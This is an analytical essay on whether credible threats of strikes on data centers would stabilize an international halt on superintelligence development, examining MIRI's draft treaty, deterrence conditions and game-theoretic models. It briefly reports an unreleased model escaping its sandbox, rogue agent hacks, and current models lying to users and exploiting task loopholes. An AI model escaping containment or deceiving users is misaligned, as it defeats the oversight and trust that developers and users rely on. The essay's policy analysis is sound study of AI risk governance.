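# Whether credible threats of force would stabilize or destabilize a global AI halt

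## The proposed halt and the threat meant to protect it

A global AI halt is a proposed international agreement to stop AI development toward superintelligence in every country until governments judge it safe to continue. Superintelligence (ASI) means AI that substantially outperforms humans at all cognitive tasks. Some advocates want to protect the halt with a standing threat of force. If a state started a forbidden project, other states would sabotage or bomb the data centers running it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), brought the idea to a wide public in 2023 when he wrote that states should be ready to bomb a rogue data center. MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 keeps military action as a last resort. Supporters think the threat would make a halt safe to join, while critics think it would make war more likely.

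The case for a halt begins with how companies build AI models. Training adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, the model's weights, until the model performs well. Engineers do not write its behavior line by line, and nobody can predict from the weights what it will do in a situation unlike its training. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (the MIRI draft), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue from this that no one knows how to give a superintelligence the goals its makers intend. They note that current models lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts, and they expect developers to get no second try with a system strong enough to disempower humanity.

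Their argument does not require certainty that AI would cause a catastrophe. They write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 percent. MIRI is far more pessimistic, and its *Summary* of the draft calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. These are all opinions about something that has never happened, but the argument for force depends heavily on them, because a government that thought the danger remote would be unlikely to risk a war over it.

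### Why one holdout could defeat a halt

MIRI describes the race as a coordination problem. Nobody gains from a machine that escapes control, but AI brings real benefits on the way there, and no state wants to fall behind its rivals. So each keeps going because the others do. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, it would buy about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China stopped together and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. (They add that no one knows how far it is from today's frontier to superintelligence.)

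The six-month figure is open to dispute. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* also puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind, but argues that much of their speed comes from training on the outputs of American models and reusing methods that American companies have already proven. It estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without that help. A slower leader therefore gives its followers less to copy, and the United States might slow down alone without losing its lead. This is a serious point about a slowdown, but it matters less for a halt that may have to last decades, because a follower who needs a year or two instead of six months would still catch up.

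On this view, a single holdout is so dangerous because a finished model is nearly impossible to take back. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialized chips to train, but only a few to run. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and no method exists for proving to a rival that every copy is gone. One successful training run might therefore end a halt, whereas an arms control treaty can survive a cheat who hides a few extra warheads.

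Most of the pressure on holdouts would be non-military. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all states to follow if the United States and China lead, some in return for security and access to AI infrastructure, others under threat of sanctions. A government would be harder to stop if it could bear sanctions and believed superintelligence would leave no one able to coerce it. For that case, Barnett says a halt probably requires credible deterrence, which in the extreme could mean using military force to disrupt a project. He acknowledges that leaders might be unwilling to commit to this, but argues that leaders frightened enough to stop their own AI programs would be frightened enough to stop someone else's. That answer is incomplete, because a leader can be very frightened of AI and even more frightened of war with a nuclear power.

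### Why data centers are the target

Chips are easier to locate than software, which can be copied for almost nothing, or ideas, which have no physical location. Frontier training needs thousands of chips working together in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. Barnett lists satellite images, analysis of power infrastructure and supply-chain records among the ways to find hidden facilities. Measured by performance, the vast majority of chips are in relatively few large data centers.

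New chips are even easier to track. The American company Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them, and the machines TSMC uses come only from the Dutch firm ASML. High-bandwidth memory, which the chips need, also comes from a handful of suppliers. Those enforcing a halt could count chips as they leave the factory.

The MIRI draft bases its limits on this physical fact. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a monitored facility. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

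The two limits belong together because the time a cluster needs to break the ban depends on its size. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At half that speed, sixteen of them would take roughly four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, while 10,000 would take a little over two days. Inspections, and in the worst case bombing, would therefore have to focus on large clusters.

Data centers are a good target only while dangerous AI needs many chips, and only until a training run has produced weights worth stealing. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At a factor of ten, a training run that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need 10²² in two years, which the same sixteen chips could do in about two weeks. This is why the draft restricts research as well as hardware. Smuggling and methods for spreading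 one training run over many small sites would also erode the limits. A strike destroys chips, cooling and electrical transformers, but not weights that have already been copied elsewhere.

### The language of deterrence

Most of the terms in this debate come from the Cold War. Deterrence means persuading a state not to act by making it expect failure or loss if it does. Speed cameras deter drivers in the same way, and they work best when drivers slow down and no one has to be fined.

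A threat can rely on denial or punishment. Denial makes the forbidden act fail. A time lock on a bank's safe, for example, means that a robber who gets into the bank leaves with nothing. Punishment inflicts harm beyond the failure of the act. American missile submarines could not have stopped a Soviet nuclear attack, but they could have destroyed Soviet cities afterwards, and Soviet leaders knew it. Sanctions are also punishment. A strike on the data center that houses a banned training run is mainly denial, although losing a building worth billions is a punishment too.

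A threat is credible when its target believes the threatener both can and will carry it out. Convincing the target that the threatener will is the harder part. During the Cold War, the United States kept a few thousand soldiers in West Berlin, deep inside East Germany. They could not have held off the Soviet army, but an attack on the city would have killed Americans, which made it much easier to believe that the United States would fight.

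A red line is the act or measurement that a state declares will trigger its response. In October 1962 President Kennedy announced that the United States would treat any nuclear missile fired from Cuba at a country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack on itself. A training run that passes 10²⁴ FLOP is harder to recognize than a missile launch, because from outside the building it looks like normal data center activity.

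Writers often confuse preemptive and preventive attacks. A state attacks preemptively when it believes an enemy is about to strike. The usual example is Israel's destruction of the Egyptian air force in June 1967, although historians still disagree about how imminent an Egyptian attack was. A state attacks preventively to stop a danger it expects later. In 1963 and 1964, before China had tested a bomb, American officials studied strikes on its nuclear installations and decided against them. MIRI writes that states alarmed about superintelligence may act "preemptively", but a raid on a half-built data center, months or years before any dangerous system exists, would be preventive. The difference matters because a preventive attacker has time to try something else first, and the state it attacks will argue that it should have.

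### What it would mean for a halt to be stable

Arguments about whether force would "stabilize" a halt often slide between several meanings of the word. A halt is stable if it passes four tests:

1. No state gains by cheating, which is to say by staying in the agreement and running a secret project.
2. No state gains by leaving. A government that can withdraw openly and then race ahead has no need to cheat.
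3. No state gains by striking first, whether to stop a rival's project or to protect its own from attack.
4. A false alarm does not start a war. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that the system was wrong. A halt with bombers behind it would need room for that kind of judgment.

The tests can conflict. A government that wants to be sure of stopping a cheat should respond quickly, even on thin evidence, but doing so makes it more likely to attack over a false alarm. Slower procedures reduce that risk but give a real cheat more time. A threat could therefore improve a halt on the first two tests and weaken it on the others, and much of the disagreement is about which effect is larger.

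Supporters of the threat argue that if every government expects a forbidden training run to fail before it finishes, no run is worth starting. A government that believes its rivals expect this too can stop its own program without fear of losing the race. If everyone believes the threat, nobody has to carry it out. Supporters say that without the threat, the most ruthless state would win by waiting for the others to stop.

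The critics reply that a government which fears for its data centers will hide them and speed up its AI work. If war over AI seems likely, they argue, each side has a reason to strike first. They also say the threat fails against a nuclear power, which will carry on if it doubts the threat and may attack first or retaliate if it believes it. Some people who accept part of this criticism still want the deterrent without the treaty. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), proposed in 2025, would have rival states deter attempts to build superintelligence by threatening to sabotage them.

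### The situation in late 2026

No global halt is in force, and companies have so far paused training voluntarily. In August OpenAI paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Anthropic then temporarily stopped some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). OpenAI delayed training again in September. On November 30 Anthropic said it had delayed its next model's pre-training, the first large stage of training, until at least January, and OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

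These companies can resume whenever they like, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, does not want a halt. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes his view that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the technology first. He therefore treats the holdout problem as a reason to continue development.

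Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill to ban superintelligence, but it is not law. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast (cited in josefely, 2026, *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*). President Trump, however, has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. That position conflicts sharply with a treaty that includes inspectors and an enforcement clause.

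The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, are at least talking. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a direct channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both governments, but the White House says "super intelligence" where Beijing says "AI". "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for all AI and does not mean ASI here. In a speech on November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. He also said they would go on competing.

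Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed, according to Bessent, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. That same week, the US Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

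Contacts between the two militaries have also grown. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) lists a two-day meeting on crisis communications in Washington at the start of November and talks in Shanghai later that month on unsafe encounters, while a memorandum on preventing accidents moves slowly. These channels matter for the fourth test because a government that sees something suspicious at a foreign data center could call before acting. Neither government's September statement mentions a right to inspect such sites.

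## What a treaty's enforcement clause would allow

Yudkowsky proposed the threat of force in a March 2023 article for TIME. A public letter had just called for a six-month pause on the largest AI systems, which he thought was far too short. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. Governments would track every sale of GPUs, the chips that train most AI models, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, he wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

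Yudkowsky's proposal goes further than ordinary arms control because it would allow attacks on countries that never joined the treaty, and would allow them over the building of a cluster, before anyone has trained anything on it. He also wrote that preventing extinction by AI should rank above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of one. Vice reported this under the headline *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, and some readers concluded that he wanted to use nuclear weapons on data centers.

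He replied on Twitter that he meant conventional strikes and still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. This answers the charge that he wanted to nuke data centers. But he also said the strikes should go ahead even if the target country had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them, and he accepted the risk that it might start a nuclear war. He agreed that most treaties bind only their signatories and that a threat against outsiders would be extraordinary.

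Yudkowsky (2026), in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, would apply the threat of force to North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs. If North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored data center, he argues, other governments should tell it to shut the site down or they will destroy it with conventional weapons. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, because that would end badly for it. He wants the threat made plainly and in advance, and cites a view among historians that Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he took Britain's polite warnings as a sign of weakness.

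The same essay compares the threat to law enforcement. Yudkowsky argues that people can live with a state's power to punish when they can predict it, can avoid it, and know the few sources it can come from. A treaty would have to turn those conditions into a procedure, and MIRI has published two drafts that attempt this. The first, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its drafters admit that they are not policymakers and do not know international law well. The later draft keeps the first one's clause on force almost word for word but assigns its supervision to a very different body.

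### From a complaint to a strike

Suppose Japan and Brazil had both joined, and Japan suspected that a Brazilian data center was conducting a banned training run. Under Article XI of the MIRI draft, Japan would notify Brazil, the agreement's Executive Council, and the head of its technical body. Brazil would have 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain. Scher and colleagues based this process on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days, and they think even five may be too slow for AI.

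If the explanation did not satisfy Japan, it could ask the Council to investigate, and the Council could send inspectors. If the Council found a violation, it could demand closer monitoring, make Brazil give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend that parties take "protective action", the draft's term for sabotage, seizure or military attack.

Japan could act without that recommendation, because Article XII lets any party take protective action on its own if it has credible evidence that someone is pursuing superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to. The target can be a party, a non-party or a private group. The permitted measures range from hacking to seizing chips to destroying AI hardware by military force. Japan would not have to prove what Brazil meant to build, because the draft treats any unauthorized training above its limits as an attempt at superintelligence.

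Any use of force is meant to come only after trade restrictions or sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk he gave while the text was still in progress, adds stepped-up inspections like those Iran accepted in its 2015 nuclear deal. He would treat holdouts as pariah states, as the Security Council has treated North Korea, and destroy AI infrastructure only if everything else failed. He also showed a map of the countries that have broken the sanctions on North Korea, which suggests that the earlier steps may have limited effect.

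The order has an exception for "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", and the state that wants to strike decides whether it is facing one. A cluster of ten thousand H100s could pass the draft's training limit well before Brazil's five days were up, and Japan might call that an emergency. With today's technology that claim would be weak, because the limit is deliberately low. By Scher and colleagues' figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation as the limit allows, and it did not cause a global catastrophe. In most cases there should be time to wait for an answer, but the draft doesn't require a frightened government to wait.

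The clause also does not oblige anyone to strike. Abecassis, one of the draft's authors, calls a defensive military coalition a key frame for understanding the agreement. But NATO members promise to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, whereas MIRI explains in its summary that parties to the halt need not enforce it against outsiders. They need only help with reasonable measures or stay out of the way. A violator would therefore have to worry about whichever party was most alarmed and had the means to act, but could hope that each party would leave enforcement to another.

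### How the draft tries to keep a strike small

Several rules in Article XII are meant to stop an attack from growing into a war. The attack must be necessary and proportionate to the aim of stopping the project. The attacker must limit harm to civilians and essential services, though only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". It may not use the attack as cover for overthrowing a government, taking resources or pursuing wider military aims. It also may not annex territory or occupy it permanently.

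The attacker must also publish a statement when the attack starts, or as soon as security permits. The statement must explain the attack's purpose, identify the activities and assets it is aimed at, set the conditions for ending it, and commit the attacker to stopping once the target meets them.

I think the most useful of the safeguards would be a public statement that names the one building under attack and explains how to end the attack. A government that has just been bombed does not know whether it faces a single raid or the start of an invasion, and it may have to decide how to respond within hours. The statement would give it a reason to hold back, but only if it believed the attacker. An attacker that had also bombed air bases or command posts would have trouble convincing it.

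The attacker must end its action if the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has ceased, the target verifiably surrenders or destroys the chips, or the attacker decides that the threat has passed. In return, parties promise not to treat "measured" protective actions as provocations or answer them with reprisals or sanctions.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements usually leave threats of force unspoken. They state theirs explicitly for two reasons. First, they consider deterrence central to the agreement and think states respond better to a threat they understand. Second, writing the threat down lets them say when force is unacceptable. The second reason seems stronger to me, because an unspoken threat comes with no rules about how much force is proportionate or when it must stop. How useful those rules are depends on whether anyone can enforce them against the attacker.

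### Leaving the agreement

Most arms control treaties let a state withdraw. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice, and the Outer Space Treaty requires a year. Article XV of the MIRI draft allows withdrawal on 12 months' notice if a state decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. Its conditions on withdrawal go beyond any that Scher and colleagues could readily find in earlier treaties.

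During those 12 months, the departing state must make itself unable to build dangerous AI by moving its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking machines to a place abroad that the Council approves, or by permanently disabling them. Once it is a non-party, the remaining parties would refuse to sell it AI chips, and they could still attack it under Article XII if they had credible evidence of a dangerous AI project.

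The drafters want to avoid another case like North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and kept its program going under Security Council sanctions. Scher and colleagues concede that preventing a repeat would be hard in practice.

A government set on building superintelligence would be foolish to follow this procedure, because it would give its rivals a year's warning and then hand over the chips it needed. It would do better to keep the chips and either announce its exit on the day it started training or announce nothing. Article XV could still help, because a state that gives notice and then refuses to move its clusters has made its intentions fairly clear, and other governments would have less need to argue over what satellite photographs show. The article works much better for other governments that want to leave, such as one that is tired of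 inspectors, has no plan to race, and could leave if it gave up its large clusters.

A country would be no safer if it never joined, since Article XII also covers non-parties. Joining at least brings access to supervised chips and, under Article XI, five days to answer an accusation. The Council may ask a non-party for information, but the draft doesn't give that country the same five days to respond, because Article XI applies only between parties.

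Scher and colleagues also describe ways to enforce the exit rules without bombing. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters. New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep running, or states could put their main data centers in third countries, where others could seize them if the owner withdrew. All of these would be far less dangerous than an airstrike. But a government would have to let a rival switch off computers its economy depended on, and the chip-based methods need security that today's chips lack. The draft leaves these methods as options and relies on the threat of protective action.

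### Who judges the evidence

Article XII does not define "credible evidence", so the attacking state decides what qualifies. It does not have to show its evidence to the Council before it strikes, and its public statement must identify the target but need not include proof. Intelligence agencies would like this, since publishing evidence can expose a source, but anyone who hadn't seen the evidence would have to guess whether the attacker was right.

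In February 2003 Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, presented intelligence on Iraqi weapons to the UN Security Council. This let other governments examine the case for war, and several rejected it. The United States and its allies invaded the next month anyway and found no stockpiles of the weapons he had described. Under Article XII, other governments might not have seen any evidence until after the attack.

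The MIRI draft also requires more agreement for an inspection than for an attack. Its Council initially has two members, the United States and China, and acts only by consensus, so either could block an inspection of a site on its own soil. The other could still act alone on its suspicions under Article XII. The book treaty avoids this problem. Its Council has 15 members, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected by the parties, and a majority can approve an inspection. If China lost that vote, it might still turn the inspectors away, but everyone would know it had refused.

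Scher and colleagues hope their deadlines are short enough for states to wait for a ruling, and add that no agreement can prevent a state from doing what it thinks its safety requires. The same is true of every rule about war, but governments that break the UN Charter's ban on force have to justify themselves and sometimes face consequences. Article XII would give them a justification in advance. It presents protective action as self-defense under Article 51 of the Charter, although Article 51 refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense.

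The draft also fits badly with Yudkowsky's comparison to law enforcement. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he says people can avoid the state's force because it comes from a few sources whose rules they can learn. But Article XII lets every party judge the evidence for itself. Although few parties could strike a distant data center, a government trying to avoid attack would still have to satisfy several foreign intelligence services at once.

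### What a review could repair

The Council reviews every protective action afterwards. If it finds that an attack was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed, it can use the same powers against the attacker as against a country that cheats. It could call for sanctions, require the attacker to give up AI hardware, or in theory recommend force. Neither treaty provides for compensation. If Japan had been wrong about Brazil, a review could clear Brazil's name and might make the next government more careful, but the people in the building would already be dead.

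Whether the Council in the MIRI draft could punish an attack depends on who the attacker is. The Council decides by consensus, and the draft has no rule that a member must step aside when the Council judges that member's conduct. A finding against an American or Chinese strike would therefore seem to need the attacker's own agreement. Washington and Beijing could jointly punish Japan for a reckless attack, but neither could expect the Council to punish the other.

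The rule on when to stop using force has the same problem, because each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions. If the United States were bombing a site and the technical body was ready to certify that work there had stopped, the United States could apparently block the certification. The target's surest way to end the strikes would be to give up or destroy its chips, but the draft does not specify who would verify that it had.

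The book treaty is tougher on attackers than the later MIRI draft. Each of the 15 Council members has one vote and the permanent Security Council members have no veto, so an attacker could be outvoted. The Council must also report on every action to a conference of all the parties. The book treaty phrases its duties, such as using sanctions before force, with "shall", the usual treaty word for a binding obligation, while the MIRI draft uses the plain present tense. Scher and colleagues do not say they meant to weaken anything, but a lawyer defending an early strike would probably prefer the MIRI draft.

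The smaller Council may be more practical. Scher and colleagues want the agreement to reflect where power lies, and they think it can respond faster if few states have to agree. It is also hard to imagine an American president or a Chinese leader submitting an airstrike to a vote of 15 countries. But the smaller Council's review would restrain almost everyone except the two states most likely to carry out a strike.

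### Whether the target would hold back

By joining the treaty, Brazil would have agreed not to retaliate against a proper protective action. After the strike, its president would have to tell Brazilians that foreign aircraft had bombed their country and that the treaty forbade them to retaliate. Read literally, the clause might even forbid Brazil to shoot at the aircraft, because parties agree that a protective action is not a "justification for the use of force".

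The promise also covers only actions that meet the requirements of Article XII, so Brazil could argue that this one was unnecessary or disproportionate and that the promise therefore did not apply. If its government believed it was innocent, it would have a grievance as well as a legal argument. The Council might eventually disagree, but Brazil would have to choose its response long before the review was over.

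The June 2025 strikes on Iran, which Scher and colleagues list as a precedent for protective action, give little reason to expect restraint. Iran fired missiles at Israel and, after the United States joined the strikes, at an American base in Qatar. Iran had not promised restraint, so this does not directly test the clause. It does show how strong the pressure to respond can be, and I doubt that signing a treaty would remove it. The states that Yudkowsky worried about in 2023 were non-parties, so they would not have signed one.

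The promise would matter more for third countries. After a strike on Brazil, its allies and trading partners would have to decide whether to join the fight, impose sanctions or do nothing. Those that had signed the agreement could cite it to justify doing nothing, and that could keep a fight between two states from spreading.

### The risk of pretext

Article XII forbids using protective action as a pretext, but a state doing so would be unlikely to admit it. Operation Desert Fox, another of Scher and colleagues' precedents, shows how motives can be mixed. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days after it obstructed UN weapons inspectors. The stated aim was to reduce Iraq's ability to make weapons of mass destruction. But the targets also included Republican Guard units and the headquarters of Saddam Hussein's security services, and a US law enacted only weeks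 earlier had endorsed efforts to remove him from power. The obstruction was real, but the bombing also served a purpose that Article XII would have forbidden, and a court would have struggled to separate the two motives.

Taiwan, the home of TSMC, would be the most dangerous case under a halt. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the agreement without signing, as it has done with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If China announced that it had credible evidence of chips secretly leaving a Taiwanese factory for a banned project, Article XII would allow it to seize chip clusters and disable facilities that directly enable AI development. The ban on permanent occupation would do little to stop China from occupying the factory, because China already claims Taiwan and could describe troops there as temporary for decades. China could then block any finding against itself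 in the Council. The United States could make a similar claim about a Chinese chip factory and block findings in the same way.

A government that has decided on war will find an excuse with or without a treaty, but the clause could make it less likely to face sanctions. Other states normally impose sanctions in response to an unjustified attack. Parties to the halt have promised not to do so if the attack was a "measured" protective action, so they would first have to settle whether it was. It would help to require the attacker to give its evidence to the technical body and to bar the attacker from voting on its own case, but neither treaty contains either rule.

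## When the threat of a strike would deter cheating

A clause that lets states bomb each other's data centers is worth its risks only if it keeps them from cheating. Supporters think it would, by making cheating less attractive and by easing each government's fear that others will cheat. Easing that fear could matter more, because governments would suspect each other from the start. Scher and colleagues expect that if countries merely volunteered their chips for monitoring, China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding some.

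### Seven conditions for deterrence

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, drawing on *Understanding Deterrence* by the political scientist Michael Mazarr. In a halt, the target is any state tempted to cheat, and the threat comes from the states that might bomb it.

1. The target cannot take the forbidden action without crossing the red line.
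2. The threateners can monitor the red line.
3. They can communicate it clearly.
4. The target believes they have the means to carry out the threat.
5. The target believes they have the will to do so.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the target could gain.
7. The target's leaders take costs and benefits into account.

Abecassis wrote the list to test MAIM, and he thinks MAIM fails. One of his objections is that AI improves in small steps, so a state can creep toward superintelligence without giving its rivals a clear reason to attack. He would draw the red line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in data centers, as the MIRI draft later did.

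An early red line is easier to see and describe, and it leaves more time to respond, but it makes a threat to strike less credible. A government might believe that others would bomb a project on the verge of superintelligence, but it would be slower to believe that they would risk a war over a warehouse with 20 H100s, even though the draft forbids such a cluster outside a monitored facility. A cheat could start with a cluster of that size and add a few chips at a time.

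The last condition does not require perfectly rational leaders. Abecassis points out that governments often avoid risks, so a high chance of losing a huge investment might stop a leader even if the gamble would pay off on average. But he adds that fear or ambition could push a leader into a gamble they would normally refuse.

### What a cheat could expect

A simple model shows how these conditions fit together. Its numbers are only an illustration, and nobody knows the real ones. Let G be what a state would gain from a violation that nobody disturbed, L what it would lose if others struck, and q the chance that they stop the project. Cheating is then worth (1 − q)G − qL on average. If obeying the halt is worth zero, the threat deters cheating when

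q > G / (G + L).

With G at 45 and L at 25, q has to exceed 45/70, or about 0.64.

To stop a project, other states have to detect it, decide to strike, and succeed. Suppose the chances of these steps are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, each assuming the earlier steps happened. Then q, the chance of all three, is about 0.50, which is too low to deter cheating even though each step is likely. If all three chances are 0.9, q is 0.73, cheating is worth about −6, and the threat deters it.

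Because the chances multiply, improving the lowest one helps most. Perfect detection would raise the combined chance only from 0.50 to 0.56, but improving the chance of success from 0.7 to 0.9 would raise it to 0.65, just enough to deter cheating.

A strike's success is hard to guarantee, though. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have. Developers can also restart a sabotaged training run from a saved copy. Missiles would do more damage to a known building than sabotage would, but leaders would hesitate longer before firing them because an open attack could start a war.

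A threat strong enough to deter cheating may still offer too little protection if deterrence fails. When q is 0.73, a leader who miscalculates and cheats anyway has a 27 percent chance of succeeding, which is far too high for a halt meant to prevent human extinction.

The result also depends heavily on G. A leader who expected superintelligence to bring a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no group of rivals could resist it, might put the gain at 200. Deterring that leader would require a q of about 0.89, or a probability above 96 percent at every step. If q stayed at 0.73, the loss would have to rise from 25 to about 75. Destroying one data center might not cause a loss that large, so the threateners would also have to put other industries or military bases at risk. Abecassis warns of this shift from denial to punishment, because threats of punishment are more likely to escalate.

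Rewards could provide some of the same deterrence more safely. Suppose the supervised chips that parties may use are worth 20 to a state, and it would lose them if caught cheating. Its loss then rises to 45, the q needed falls to 0.50, and the weaker of the two threats above would be just about enough. But *Credible Commitments*, a set of lecture notes on bargaining between states, points out that a threat is costly when it fails and a promise is costly when it succeeds, so a halt that relied on rewards would have to keep providing them for decades.

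A threat also needs an assurance that a government won't be attacked if it obeys the halt. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that the pain has to depend on what the victim does, so the victim must know what will cause it and what will prevent it. If a government expected an attack whatever it did, the threat would give it no reason to obey. If it believed that obeying still left a one-in-ten chance of being bombed by mistake, the q needed in the original example would rise from 0.64 to 0.68.

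### Fear of a rival's secret project

So far the model has given compliance a value of zero, but a state that complies could lose badly if a rival cheats and nobody stops it. Let r be the chance of that and S the resulting loss, so the expected loss from complying is rS. If S is 200 and r is 0.1, compliance is worth −20. Cheating, at the stronger threat, is worth −6, so the state cheats. If r falls to 0.02, compliance is worth −4 and the state complies, even though the threat against it hasn't changed.

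A state switches from complying to cheating when r, the chance that its rival cheats unstopped, rises above about 0.03. At the stronger threat, a rival that tries to cheat gets through 27 percent of the time, so a state will comply if it thinks its rival is less than about 11 percent likely to try. The rival faces the same choice, so both comply if each trusts the other that much. If neither does, both cheat, which confirms their distrust.

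Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, find a similar situation in a more detailed model. Two states choose whether to race or pause, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The better choice depends on the gap between the two states, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control of the AI, and how uncertain the technology is. Under some conditions, which the paper calls Trust, both states prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, but each is afraid to pause alone. Under others, which it calls Preemption, each state fears its rival's lead more than catastrophe, and both race.

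The model's four variables do not include the chance, q, that someone stops a racing state by force. Adding it would make racing less attractive, and a strong enough threat could move two states from Preemption to Trust. They would still need to trust each other, and diplomacy and inspections would have to build that trust. With the numbers used above, q would have to exceed 0.91 before a state did better to comply even when it was sure that its rival would cheat.

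The threat of a strike might be most useful in a lopsided race. Roussel and colleagues describe a case, which they call Subversion, where the leading state is frightened enough to pause but the trailing state sees a chance to overtake it and keeps going, so only the trailing state needs deterring. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Its main result, that a pause can be in a state's own interest, helps that campaign, but the reasoning is open enough for critics to test it with different numbers.

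The simple model's figure of −6 for cheating rests on the assumption that a state's own program would protect it from its rival's. That is generous, since a program that has been bombed can't protect the state. If a state whose project has been stopped is still exposed to its rival, the value of cheating falls from −6 to about −21 when r is 0.1. Compliance is worth −20, so the state narrowly complies. And if the real danger is a superintelligence that escapes its makers, having one's own would be no defense, so fear of a rival is a reason to cheat only for leaders who think a second superintelligence could keep them safe from the first.

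Even leaders who greatly fear a catastrophe might not hold back unless they are threatened. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why by comparing a nuclear standoff with a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches humans across all cognitive tasks. In the standoff, a state that waits survives, because its rival fears retaliation. Let D be the damage from a nuclear war and π the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy. Apart from a fixed cost, the prize needed to justify striking first is (1 − π)D/π, which grows with the damage. If π is one in ten, the prize must be worth nine times the damage.

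In the paper's AGI race, waiting does not change the chance of catastrophe, because the rival carries on regardless. The size of the disaster therefore does not affect the decision, and a leader who expects the end of the world has no more reason to wait than one who expects a bad recession. If a state could enforce a halt on its rival as well as stopping its own program, stopping would make it safer. This is a better argument for the threat than the wish to punish cheats, because it explains how even frightened governments could end up racing.

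Roussel and colleagues are more hopeful that fear alone could produce a pause. In their model, each state pauses out of self-interest if it thinks losing control would be bad enough, partly because pausing avoids the risk its own program would have created. Pausing helps a lot if that state was likely to finish first, but very little if someone else would finish a few months later.

### The puzzle of belief

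A government that is sure superintelligence would kill everyone has no reason to build it, so no threat is needed to deter it. A government that thinks the danger is imaginary may want superintelligence badly, but it may also doubt that anyone would risk a war over such a danger. The threat could therefore be hardest to believe for the governments it is meant to deter. Scher and colleagues accept that these governments are the targets, and want force available to deter those who wrongly think a recklessly built superintelligence would benefit them.

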